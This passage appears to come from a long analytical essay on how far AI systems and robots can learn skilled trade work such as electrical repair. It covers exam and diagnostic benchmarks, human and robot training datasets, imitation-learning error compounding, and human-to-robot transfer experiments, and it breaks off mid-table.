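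Cheap robots might slow this process down. In *How to Build a House in One Day*, an essay about building houses with humanoid robots, Vernon (2023) says that rising labour costs have already moved the making of windows, doors and roof trusses off the building site. If robots made labour cheap, some of that work might return, because simple materials make a crew easier to supply. Vernon wonders whether builders would go back to mixing concrete on site. For Vernon, humanoids are appealing because they can use the tools and techniques that people have refined over centuries. Task redesign therefore competes with the robots that Figure wants to build, since a manufacturer has less reason to simplify plumbing as robots that work like plumbers get cheaper.

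Vernon also notes that builders who work step by step can cut each piece to allow for a warped board or an earlier mistake, whereas a factory-made wall arrives finished. If the floor beneath it slopes, somebody on site still needs the skill to correct for it.

Repair work in existing buildings is the main difficulty for redesign. A plug-in connector is useful only if there is another connector to plug it into, and the house with the flickering lights has old cable joints that somebody must find and remake. Better products will make new houses easier to repair, but those houses may not need repairs for decades. Redesign can therefore help less in trades where repairs make up more of the work. One partial solution is to abandon a bad circuit and run a new one instead of tracing the fault. If labour were cheap enough, this might cost less, and nobody would need to know which point to test first.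 The new cable would still have to go through the old walls, unless the owner accepted plastic trunking along the skirting board.

### Untrained hands with expert instructions

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who work with the research group Forethought, expect, like Lee, that AI systems will direct people's physical work before robots can take it over. They expect this stage, which they call AI-directed human labour, to come first because it doesn't require better robots. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and an AI system watches what they do, gives each of them specific advice in real time, and uses the recordings to improve how whole factories run. The explosion in the title is the very fast growth they expect later, once robots can build more robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes the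 same order of events.

There is good reason to think they are right about the order. Physical Intelligence points out that telling a robot to pick up the knife achieves nothing if the robot lacks the basic skill of picking things up. A person already has that skill, so the same instruction is enough.

Suppose a trainee arrives at the old house with a camera, an earpiece and a meter. The AI system identifies the panel, asks the owner when the flickering began, chooses a circuit to disconnect and explains where to put the probes. At the suspect terminal, it asks whether the screw turns. The trainee can answer that, although nobody could have explained beforehand what "snug" means. If the trainee is unsure, the system can suggest comparing it with a sound screw on the next terminal. Autor's imagined YouTube video could not have helped him like this, because it could not adjust its instructions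 to his different fuse box.

The method works for unwritten knowledge if the AI system has somehow acquired it. It also avoids much of the difficulty with touch, because the worker can feel. However, it cannot replace manual practice. Good instructions might help a beginner find a loose terminal, but not lay a sound weld at the first attempt. Trades that rely mostly on diagnosing faults should therefore change sooner than trades that rely mostly on manual skill.

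Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from people who leave office work for manual jobs. They call their paper a rough research note and acknowledge the uncertainty. Only the doubling from more productive workers concerns individual skill, and it rests partly on studies of people who already do the same job. One of these studies implies that a worker better than almost everyone else in the job produces about 1.6 times the average. That study doesn't measure how much help someone with no electrical experience would need to match an electrician.

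Safety is a weak point, because an untrained worker cannot tell when an instruction is wrong, and a mistake with a live circuit may be fatal. Davidson and Hadshar expect regulation and people's ability to adapt to determine how quickly this happens. Where the law reserves wiring for licensed electricians, a firm might have one of them supervise several trainees remotely. The electrician's expertise would then be less scarce, even though no robot had taken anyone's job. Davidson and Hadshar think pay for manual work might become more equal, though they are unsure whether it would rise or fall.

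Guided work would also help the robot companies. Every job would produce a first-person video, along with the instructions, the meter readings and some indication of whether the repair worked. These records could be better for training a robot than a silent video of an expert, and customers would have paid for much of them.

### When something else sets the date

Someone could also accept that the knowledge is missing but think this hardly affects the date of automation, because hardware, cost or rules will take longer. Lee comes close to this view. Holson names reliability and safety as the biggest remaining bottleneck. He notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Even so, the recent demonstrations cut his estimate for home robots from at least fifteen years away to at least six. Vernon lists inspectors and customers among the bottlenecks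 that would remain once robots could build a house.

Reliability belongs on that list only with a qualification, since a robot may be unreliable because it has never encountered the rare cases. Holson himself links the problem to the amount of data. Rules may also be looser for some building work than for driving. Vernon observes that cutting a board in the wrong place does less harm than running over a pedestrian, although a bad electrical joint can burn a house down.

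Binder rejects most of this view. He says hardware is not the bottleneck, and Hausman and Springenberg agree that robots have lacked intelligence, not better bodies. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is a good reply to Brooks's films of the woman with the matches, though a hook's wearer can feel some of the load through the cable that works it. Binder thinks rules will delay robots but not stop them, because places that allow robots will grow rich.

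Binder also doubts that a few leftover tasks would matter much. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers. In a single trade, this would mean that the existing electricians could handle the difficult old houses while robots did everything else. But he assumes AI that can do any remote job as well as a person, which he says current systems are not close to. His argument therefore leaves open how much a less capable system could do without the missing knowledge.

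### The points in dispute

These views rest on different answers to four questions of fact:

1. How much craft knowledge is already on record, and in what form? Lee thinks that textbooks leave out a great deal. An AI system that guides untrained workers needs to have most of the diagnostic knowledge already, while a robot also needs recordings of movement and perhaps of force.
2. How well do robots learn manual skill from people, and how far does it transfer? Physical Intelligence expects a broad base of skills to make each new job cheap to learn. Holson's rule of thumb suggests that the cost climbs steeply as the surroundings become less familiar, and Brooks expects little dexterity without touch.
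3. Will tradespeople pass on what they know? Figure assumes that enough people will film their work for money. Sutton's argument needs much less cooperation, and push-fit pipes need none from the plumbers who know how to solder.
4. Do machines need the craftsman's knowledge in the first place? Binder expects engineers to build work around machines, whereas Vernon expects robots to take over the existing techniques. The history of crafts that machines have already taken over should show which happened more often, and how long it took.

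## How much trade knowledge is already on record

Anyone can buy the electrical code, manufacturers' manuals and apprentices' textbooks. Electricians also describe odd faults to one another on trade forums, which puts some otherwise unwritten knowledge on record. There is also plenty of film of people working with their hands, though few of those who shot it had robots in mind. Recordings of robots at work are much scarcer, and hardly any seem to show a job that an electrician, plumber or welder would be paid for.

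### Codes, manuals and exam papers

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. One part in 100,000 of that would fill about 10,000 thick manuals, so the total could easily include the trades' written knowledge.

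Some licensing questions are on record too. *KMMLU* (2024), a Korean test for language models, contains 35,030 questions, mostly from licence exams, in subjects including gas technology and aircraft maintenance. Some of those exams require at least nine years of industry experience. However, the questions in *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) come from copyrighted certification exams, so the researchers cannot share them.

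Candidates for an electrician's licence in Utah did better on practical tests than on written ones. State figures for the year to August 2025 show that 44% of 1,259 candidates passed the code paper for journeyman electricians, and 56% of 1,025 passed the theory paper. On the practical tests, 73% passed at bending conduit (the pipe that protects cables), 76% at wiring a light controlled by several switches, and 97% at connecting a transformer. Machines would presumably do better on the written papers than on the practical tests, and a high mark on the code paper would be much weaker evidence of competence in a machine than in a person, who has usually picked up the manual skill by the time of the exam.

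Scores for AI models on the same papers are hard to find, and the nearest substitutes test engineers' knowledge. *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (2025) cites an early trial in which models such as GPT-4 lacked the specialist knowledge for the certification exam for designers of heating and air-conditioning systems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had 94 experts write and review questions in 35 areas of power engineering. In December 2025 it warned that accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50% in some cases, the American Public Power Association reported. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored best, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have released much stronger models since, so scores on a new test would probably be higher. The weakness on open-ended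 questions matters most, because householders report problems such as flickering lights without a list of possible answers to choose from.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of fault-finding. It started from 118 rules that engineers had refined over several years for equipment such as air handlers, chillers and boilers. Each rule links a pattern of sensor readings to the things a technician should check. Software turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions, most of which involve choosing the right check for a given machine and its readings. The best of 29 models scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45%.

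The models scored higher than working technicians on a test of a skill that is supposed to come only with years of practice. But when De Silva and colleagues reversed the conditions in some questions so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. Its score also fell by 13.8 points when they offered ten options instead of four. The model seems to have matched familiar symptoms with familiar remedies without checking that the readings supported the match. That may be good enough for common faults, but an electrician with the same habit would go on blaming the usual joint after the meter showed it was sound. The practitioners' low average should also be read with caution, because the only answer counted as right was the one the rule's writers had given, and a technician might have sensible reasons for checking something else first.

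Judging a weld relies more on the eye, and much less of the knowledge it requires is in print. For *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?*, Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked welding instructors for photographs from shop floors and training centres, and collected others from the internet. An expert then judged whether each weld was acceptable for boats and camper vans, for aircraft, and for farm equipment. Of 95 shop-floor welds, the expert accepted 43 for boats and campers but only 12 for aircraft, so the judgement depends on what people in each industry will tolerate as well as on the weld itself.

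GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models they tried, had an F1 score of 0.675 on the internet photographs and 0.536 on the new ones from the shop floor. F1 reaches 1 when a model accepts exactly the welds that the expert accepted. Khvatskii and colleagues infer that the model relied on pictures from its training data. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because F1 tends to be higher when more of the welds are acceptable. For farm use, the expert accepted 41 of 58 internet welds but only 26 of 95 from the shop floor. The gap is only about 0.04 or 0.05 on another of the study's measures, which reflects how often a model ranks an acceptable weld above an unacceptable one. GPT-4o is also long out of date, so the more lasting fact may be that researchers who wanted expert verdicts on welds had to make their own collection, which came to 153 usable pictures.

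### From reading to doing

A randomised trial in a biology laboratory comes closer to testing whether people can use recorded knowledge to succeed at manual tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt a series of practical tasks. The participants received training only in safety and the use of AI models. They knew the goals, but had to find the procedures, choose the materials and learn the handling themselves. About half could use the internet without AI, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

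Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it finished the main sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. AI did seem to help people get further, as the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

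This does not prove that hands-on skill cannot be learned from records. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, which is a failure of knowledge rather than manual skill. In another, 55% of people without AI and 69% of those with it succeeded after learning from text, film and unlimited attempts. Far fewer people completed every task, partly because each task is another chance to fail. If each of three tasks had a 40% chance of success, only about 6% of people would complete all three. Rewiring a house involves far more steps, and an electrician does not get unlimited attempts.

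The trial is also only a partial test of the AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar expect. Participants typed about 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded pictures. These novices had to notice that something was wrong and ask about it, whereas a system that watched the work continuously could interrupt them before they made a mistake.

### Film of people and recordings of robots

YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, or some 307 million hours, according to Goldberg (2025) in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. Nobody seems to have counted how much of it shows trade work, but if one hour in 10,000 did, there would be about 30,000 hours, or fifteen years of one electrician's full-time work. Goldberg objects that two-dimensional video does not give the exact movements of fingers and objects in three dimensions, and he does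 not expect anyone to solve that in the foreseeable future. Software has since made some progress. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which describes a robot foundation model from China, draws on a method that automatically reconstructs the hands in ordinary first-person video. It is unclear whether the result is accurate enough for tasks such as using a screwdriver in a terminal.

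Researchers have also filmed people specifically to train machines. The table sets two of these collections beside some robot datasets and Generalist's private one.

| Collection | Hours | Tasks | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | 829 | 194 | People's hands at a table, tracked by a headset |
| EgoVerse | 1,362 | 1,965 | 2,087 people's hands in 240 places |
| AgiBotWorld-Beta (part used by Qwen) | about 2,400 | about 200 | A two-armed robot with grippers |
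| RH20T | about 1,100 | over 140 | Robot arms, including force and sound |
| Open-H-Embodiment | 780 | surgery and related tasks | 20 kinds of medical robot |
| Generalist | over 500,000 | "millions of activities" | People wearing or holding recording devices |

In describing its public sources, the Qwen report mentions tabletops, kitchens and household chores, but no wiring, pipework or welding. Generalist says its recordings come from homes, warehouses, factories and other workplaces. If 1% of those recordings showed electrical work, that would be 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work for one electrician.

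Surgery is ahead of the building trades in recording its work. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) gathers recordings from more than 50 institutions, and 489 of its 780 hours come from CMR Surgical, whose machines surgeons already use to operate. These machines can log their own movements during normal work, whereas an electrician holds the screwdriver directly, so somebody has to add recording equipment first.

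Large robot datasets can also lack variety. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration between 21 institutions, pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. But *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* (2023) found that 55 of the 73 datasets in that pool covered single-arm work and only one covered two-arm work. Electricians routinely hold a cable in one hand and tighten the terminal with the other. Collecting robot data can also be slow, and one earlier dataset, for a robot called RT-1, took 17 months.

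### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, who teaches at Berkeley and co-founded a company that makes parcel-sorting robots, published the best-known estimate of this shortage in August 2025. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest dataset that combined video with a robot's movements came to about one year. At that rate of collection, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

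The figure was about right for the time. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on over 10,000 hours (1.1 years) of data. Another estimate puts the Open X-Embodiment data at 1/200,000 of the tokens in a language model's corpus. Such ratios depend heavily on what counts as a token. If the corpus has 20 trillion tokens, 1/200,000 of it spread over a million recordings is 100 tokens each. RT-1 used 11 tokens for every movement and made about three movements a second, so 100 tokens would cover about three seconds. Counting more tokens per recording could easily shrink the gap tenfold.

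The wait would be 100,000 years only if companies never collected data any faster. Suppose they collect one year of data in the first year and *g* times as much each year as the year before. After *n* years they have (*g*ⁿ − 1)/(*g* − 1) years of data. They reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years if collection doubles annually, or about 6 if it grows tenfold annually. Every eight hours of teleoperation by one operator yields just eight more hours of data, as Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in an interview that The Robot Report republished as *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), but a company can hire more operators. About 440,000 people working full time could record 100,000 years of data, or 877 million hours, in a year, if they had the equipment and somebody paid them. If, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for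 training, the number of people needed would be higher.

Public robot data have grown slowly. The Qwen report, from June 2026, lists 11,420 hours of it, or 1.3 years, and over 3,600 of those hours come from a simulator. The team made another 24,808 synthetic hours by taking 1,933 hours of first-person film and using software to replace the hands with the arms of fifteen different robots. Each hour of film yields nearly thirteen hours of data. The synthetic data should help a model control unfamiliar robots, but they add no new objects, places or faults.

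Private collection has moved much faster. In November 2025, three months after Goldberg's article, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours of recordings and declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". By April 2026 Generalist had over half a million hours, or about 57 years. If it kept adding hours at the same rate, it would need around 1,600 years to collect 100,000 years of recordings. If its total kept growing by a factor of about 4.4 a year, it would need about five. Two announcements from one company are too little evidence to tell which projection is closer, and Generalist gave no new total when it released its next model in August 2026. Goldberg could also reply that these are recordings of people, whereas he was counting recordings of robots.

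### How much would be enough?

The target of 100,000 years of data is itself doubtful. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, it corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. Potter notes that GPT-3, the 2020 model that made many people take language models seriously, trained on about 300 billion. That is only 1,700 years at the same reading speed. Starting from one year of data, collectors would reach 1,700 years in about eleven years if the total doubled annually, or about four if it grew tenfold annually.

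A robot can also start with what a language model has already learned. The Qwen team built its robot model on one trained on text and images, so it did not have to learn from robot recordings what a breaker looks like or does. Generalist says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings and still needed only about an hour of robot data to adapt it to each of several simple tasks, such as folding boxes. Evidently, 57 years of data were enough to be useful, but how much skill these models gain is a separate question.

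The information needed to become an electrician can fit into much less than 100,000 years of experience. Someone who starts an apprenticeship at eighteen has been awake for about 105,000 hours, and qualifies after perhaps another 8,000 at work. That makes 13 years of experience, and Generalist has more than four times as much. This comparison makes the machines look better than they are, since people learn far more from each hour than current software does and have a sense of touch throughout.

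Goldberg thinks the error could go the other way, because handling objects is more complex than language and robots may need more data than chatbots did. His own company offers some support. Ambi Robotics collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels, and they still drop one a few times an hour. He nonetheless recommends Ambi's approach, which is to use conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell and then collect data as it works. That approach is plainly working for parcels. But a robot electrician would have to be good enough for someone to let it into a house before it could collect data there, and Goldberg himself expects the trades to be safe for a long time.

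Hours of recordings are a poor guide to how much trade knowledge is still unrecorded, because the total required is uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more. Which parts of the work the existing collections leave out matters more, since another 50 years of recordings of laundry folding would do little to help a robot do an electrician's job.

### What the records leave out

Force and touch are the most obvious omissions. Of the nine robot datasets in the Qwen report, only RH20T is described as recording force, and it supplies about a tenth of the robot hours. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025) lists another dataset, ARIO, with over three million samples, some of which include touch. Both are exceptions, and touch is slow to collect even with good sensors. Xu (2025) points out in *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* that a touch sensor gives information only about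 the spot it is in contact with. A robot therefore has to test the terminal screws in a panel one at a time, even though a single photograph can show them all.

Records contain few mistakes and recoveries because most people who make them want to show the job going well. An instructional film rarely shows a plumber working on the wrong pipe, for example. People who prepare training data may remove more mistakes. The Qwen team filters out recordings with sudden changes or extreme values, which is a sensible way to catch faulty sensors but could also discard a recording of a screwdriver slipping off a screw. Some developers collect errors on purpose. Zhong and colleagues say that π0's training data included corrections and recoveries, and the welding instructors who photographed bad welds for Khvatskii's group also explained how to fix them. Other developers could easily do the same, so future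 records may include more mistakes and recoveries.

Rare faults take much longer to record. If an electrician meets a certain fault once a year, a camera has to run for about 2,000 working hours to catch it once, and for 200,000 to catch it a hundred times. A collection the size of all the robot data in the Qwen report would contain about six examples, even if every hour showed electricians at work. Staging the fault on a bench would be quicker, but only for faults that somebody already knows about. Written records are also biased towards common cases. In DiagnosticIQ, 58% of the questions concern air handlers, because they are the most common equipment at most sites and the experts wrote more rules for them.

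Old buildings are almost entirely missing from the datasets in the Qwen report. No dataset there is described as including a loft or a crawl space, and a robot arm bolted to a table never has to reach a cable behind a joist. More filming could supply general experience of such places, but not the facts about a particular house, such as where the cable joints are hidden, unless the camera happened to go there. Electricians often arrive without those facts too, and find them by lifting a board, testing a circuit or asking the neighbours.

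## How well robots learn manual skill from people

The gaps in the recordings matter less if a robot can learn a job from a few hours of demonstrations than if it needs thousands of hours. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much data robots need to learn household chores and simple assembly. Robots can learn a new task from surprisingly little data, but they still often fail at it, and few experiments involve work similar to an electrician's.

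### What the training software minimises

A demonstration consists of thousands of pairs. Each pair holds an observation *o*, which is what the cameras and joint sensors registered at one moment, and an action *a*, which is what the operator made the robot do next. The action is a list of numbers for where each hand moves, how it turns and how far the gripper opens. Suppose the operator moved the gripper 10 mm to the left, and the network, given the same images, predicts 7 mm. The error is 3 mm, and its square, 9, is the loss for that pair. The training software adjusts the network *f* to make the average loss as small as possible:

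loss = average of ‖*f*(*o*) − *a*‖² over all recorded pairs

Squared error causes trouble when people do a job in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass a cable to the left of a joist and half to the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the joist. Many recent robot models avoid this with a method called flow matching. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, describe a typical version from the Toyota Research Institute. The software blends a recorded movement *A* with random noise *ε*, using a fraction *τ* of the movement and 1 − *τ* of the noise, and trains the network to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

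loss = ‖*f*(*o*, *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, *τ*) − (*A* − *ε*)‖²

When the robot is working, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions until it arrives at a movement. Depending on the starting noise, the movement may go to the left or right of the joist, but it should rarely go into it. Toyota's model produces 1.6 seconds of movement at a time.

### Why small errors compound

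Both formulas use observations from the expert's work. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) likewise defines the goal of plain imitation as minimizing expected loss over the situations the expert encounters. The robot drifts into other situations, where it has no example to copy, so its next prediction is worse and it drifts further.

Suppose a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and any failure spoils the job. It would complete a 50-step job about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If each step is 1.6 seconds of movement, that job lasts 80 seconds. A four-hour job would have 9,000 steps, and to complete it 90% of the time, the robot could fail at only about one step in 85,000. No electrician is that accurate. Electricians drop screws and strip too much insulation off wires, but they notice and fix these mistakes, which this calculation doesn't allow for.

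Theorists allow for it by counting wrong steps. Let *H* be the number of steps and *p* the chance of a mistake at each step while the robot is still in familiar situations. If the robot can correct every mistake at once, it makes *pH* wrong steps on average, which is half a step in the example. If it can never get back on track, a mistake at the first step spoils all *H* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *H* − 1, and so on. The average number of wrong steps is then at most

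*p*(*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1) = *pH*(*H* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the length of the job. The exact averages in the example are about 11 wrong steps in a job of 50 and 37 in a job of 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the same explanation for the square, that a learner may be unable to recover after a mistake.

### Correction and practice

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced. The learner trains on the demonstrations and then tries the job itself. An expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner got into, including the bad ones. The software adds these situations and actions to the data, retrains the learner, and repeats the cycle. In the original tests, the method beat earlier ones at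 steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. If the expert can always recover from a mistake while losing at most *μ* steps, the average number of wrong steps falls to roughly *μpH*. With *μ* = 3, the 50-step job would have 1.5 wrong steps instead of 11.

That condition matters because the 2020 analysis also proves that, in the worst case, consulting the expert gains nothing, since some mistakes can't be fixed. A robot can retighten a loose screw, but it can't lengthen a cable it has cut too short inside a wall. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that most of the experiments in which DAgger did better did not isolate the effect of task length, so the gains may have had other causes. The square law therefore describes what can happen but doesn't predict how any particular robot will perform.

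A robot can improve on its teachers by practicing. Physical Intelligence used π\*0.6, its reinforcement learning method from November 2025, to train specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model, released that April, that matches each specialist's success rate and sometimes works faster.

The newer model learned partly from the specialists' attempts. Physical Intelligence labels recordings with information such as how fast and how well the robot worked, and an operator can then ask the model for fast, good work. Clumsy attempts would teach the model to be clumsy if they weren't labeled, so the labels let the company keep attempts that others would throw away. This partly makes up for the lack of mistakes in most collections. But someone or something has to judge the attempts, which is easy for a folded shirt and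 harder for an electrical joint, because a bad joint may work for years before it overheats.

### More hours or more places

The evidence favours spending a fixed filming budget on recording a thousand electrical panels once each rather than one panel a thousand times. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations a robot learned from, then tested it in new places with new objects. Performance followed an approximate power law, *Y* = *βX*^*α*, where *X* is the number of training places or objects. They found no clear law for the number of demonstrations when the places and objects were fixed. They predicted that a robot would need 1,191 combinations of place and object to score 0.99 out of 1 at putting a computer mouse where it belongs. This prediction extrapolates a long way from six data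 points, but working on a panel in a loft would presumably require more varied training than placing a mouse on a desk.

First-person video is a cheap source of varied training data. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it, gave each model the same robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on a robot whose hands have 22 movable joints. The tasks were rolling up a shirt, dealing a single card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include partial credit, such as 0.4 for just picking up the tongs, so 0.71 is not a 71% success rate.

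Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted people's hand movements in videos they had not trained on. The error *L* followed *L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D* almost exactly. *D* must be in thousands of hours of video, although the paper defines it as hours, because the formula would otherwise give a negative error at 20,000 hours. Each doubling of the video reduces the error by about 0.002, so equal improvements need more and more video. The error would reach zero at about three million hours, so the formula must stop holding before then.

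This collection is closer to the trades than the public collections are. About 8% of its hours, or about 1,600, fall under "construction and hardware", and about 2,400 more fall under repair services, with electronics and furniture workshops among the most common settings. It is unclear how much of the collection shows wiring.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) got a less encouraging result. The researchers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to 1,850. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting how far the wrist would move fell by about a fifth, but predictions of wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently improve. The success rate in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so either rise could be due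 to chance.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that software estimates hand positions from video too roughly to teach fine movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments once they touch something. Their result bears directly on electrical work, because tightening a screw is mostly turning the wrist and pressing with the fingers. It may conflict less with the findings of Zheng and colleagues than it appears to, because Zheng's group had eleven times as much video and measured prediction errors on human hands, not robots. The group's robots did get better at delicate tasks, however.

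*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) also supports the general trend. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours, while the robot data stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues also confirmed that variety helps. When they trained only on EgoDex, which shows hands at a table, the wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as when they trained on a similar amount of video from several sources.

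### How far human recordings replace robot data

Film of people can replace only part of the robot data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how much it adds. Their robot already knew how to tidy, clear tables and pack eggs. For each task, people wearing cameras filmed three to five hours of something the robot data lacked:

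- Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%.
- Success at tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home rose from 25% to 50%.
- The score for clearing a table with new kinds of object on it rose from 53% to 63%.
- Accuracy at sorting eggs by colour, which the robot had never done, rose from 57% to 78%.

In each case, the robots mostly learned from the film which objects go where. The team did not try to extract grip from the videos, because it is hard to judge how far a hand is open while it holds something, so the robot learned to grip from robot data alone. The film also helped only models that had already trained on many robots, places and tasks. Film of electricians might therefore teach a robot to look under the landing floorboards, if it had already learned from other training how to lift a floorboard.

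A handheld gripper narrows the gap between human and robot hands. In *UMI-Bridge* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Simple AI recorded people working with the same 3D-printed gripper that they fitted to their robot. They tested the robot on wiping stains and sorting fruit and vegetables, with 20 attempts at each task:

| Robot demonstrations used | Robot data alone | With human recordings added |
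|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Half | 47.5% | 80.0% |
| All | 62.5% | 95.0% |

A robot that learned from people and a quarter of the robot demonstrations succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, compared with 25 of 40 for one trained on all the robot demonstrations alone. That difference could be luck, but when both had the same amount of robot data, the gaps were too large for that. Learning from people saved robot time but not human effort. The full robot data came to roughly three hours per task, while people spent about sixteen hours per task with the handheld gripper and made 4,000 recordings.

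The same robot also placed a cup on a coaster in 85% of attempts and a snack in a tray in 90%, without any robot demonstrations of either task. To make recordings for this method, an electrician would have to wire panels with pincers instead of fingers. Pincers would make some jobs slower and others impossible, so the recordings would not capture exactly what the electrician normally does.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng and colleagues used even fewer robot demonstrations. After one robot demonstration of each new task and 100 human demonstrations filmed in a matching set-up, their robot folded shirts with 88% success and unscrewed water bottles with 55%. It first needed a bridging stage of training on 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras at the same kinds of table. Without either that stage or the large video collection, the robot failed.

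Robots can also learn from data other than film. Lin and colleagues compared 89 versions of a robot model in 2,835 real attempts and 58,000 simulated ones. Data from other kinds of robot helped with unfamiliar tasks and conditions, as did pictures paired with questions, answers and descriptions. Translating movements into a small vocabulary of codes made no significant difference. In simulation, having the model write out its reasoning before moving made no significant difference either. Language seems to help a model understand what a job involves more than it helps with how to move.

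### What a few hours of demonstrations buy

In December 2025 Physical Intelligence adapted its model to Holson's household challenges, which included washing a greasy pan, turning a sock inside out and unlocking a door with a key. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the work. When the company gave the same data to a model that had learned from images and text but not from robots, it completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through the work.

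At nine hours per task, one person could demonstrate 200 different electrical tasks in 1,800 hours, less than a year's work. Making recordings on this scale would hardly delay automation, but these robots failed about half the time, and making them reliable may take far more data than getting them to this level. A Google DeepMind robot trained on 2,000 demonstrations laced a neatly arranged shoe 70% of the time. The success rate on a messier version of the task was 40%, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

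Some failures came from the robot's hand rather than a lack of data. Physical Intelligence solved three of Holson's five top-level challenges, and the hand was the obstacle in the other two. The robot could not attempt the hardest laundry task, hanging up an inside-out dress shirt, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

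### Touch

Holson had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both without force sensors, and he told Béchard that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. This is a problem for Brooks's argument about touch. Turning a key also requires far better accuracy than the one to three centimetres that Brooks had quoted from Holson.

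A camera can see whether a key has gone in or whether peanut butter is spreading under a knife, but it can't see that a terminal is loose. A robot could try each screw and watch for movement, and the current in its motors would give a rough idea of the resistance. That probably would not distinguish a good joint from one with half its wire strands broken.

Data on finger movements help robots learn even without data on touch. When Zheng and colleagues trained their robots only on wrist movements, the robots often held tools too weakly or closed the hand too soon. Researchers have started to record touch as well, and *Ego2Real* (2026) concerns robots that learn two-handed work from first-person demonstrations that include touch. The most useful test for the trades would be to train the same robot with and without touch data on faults that a camera cannot see.

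### Wires, welds and gallbladders

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, is the best survey of what robots could do at the start of 2026. The table gives some of its collected results for fine handwork, with napkin folding for comparison.

| Task | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in four types of rigid connector, including USB and HDMI | 100% | 27 seconds each |
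| Plugging flexible cables into battery packs, at the battery maker CATL | 99% | About as fast as a person |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About a fifth of human speed |
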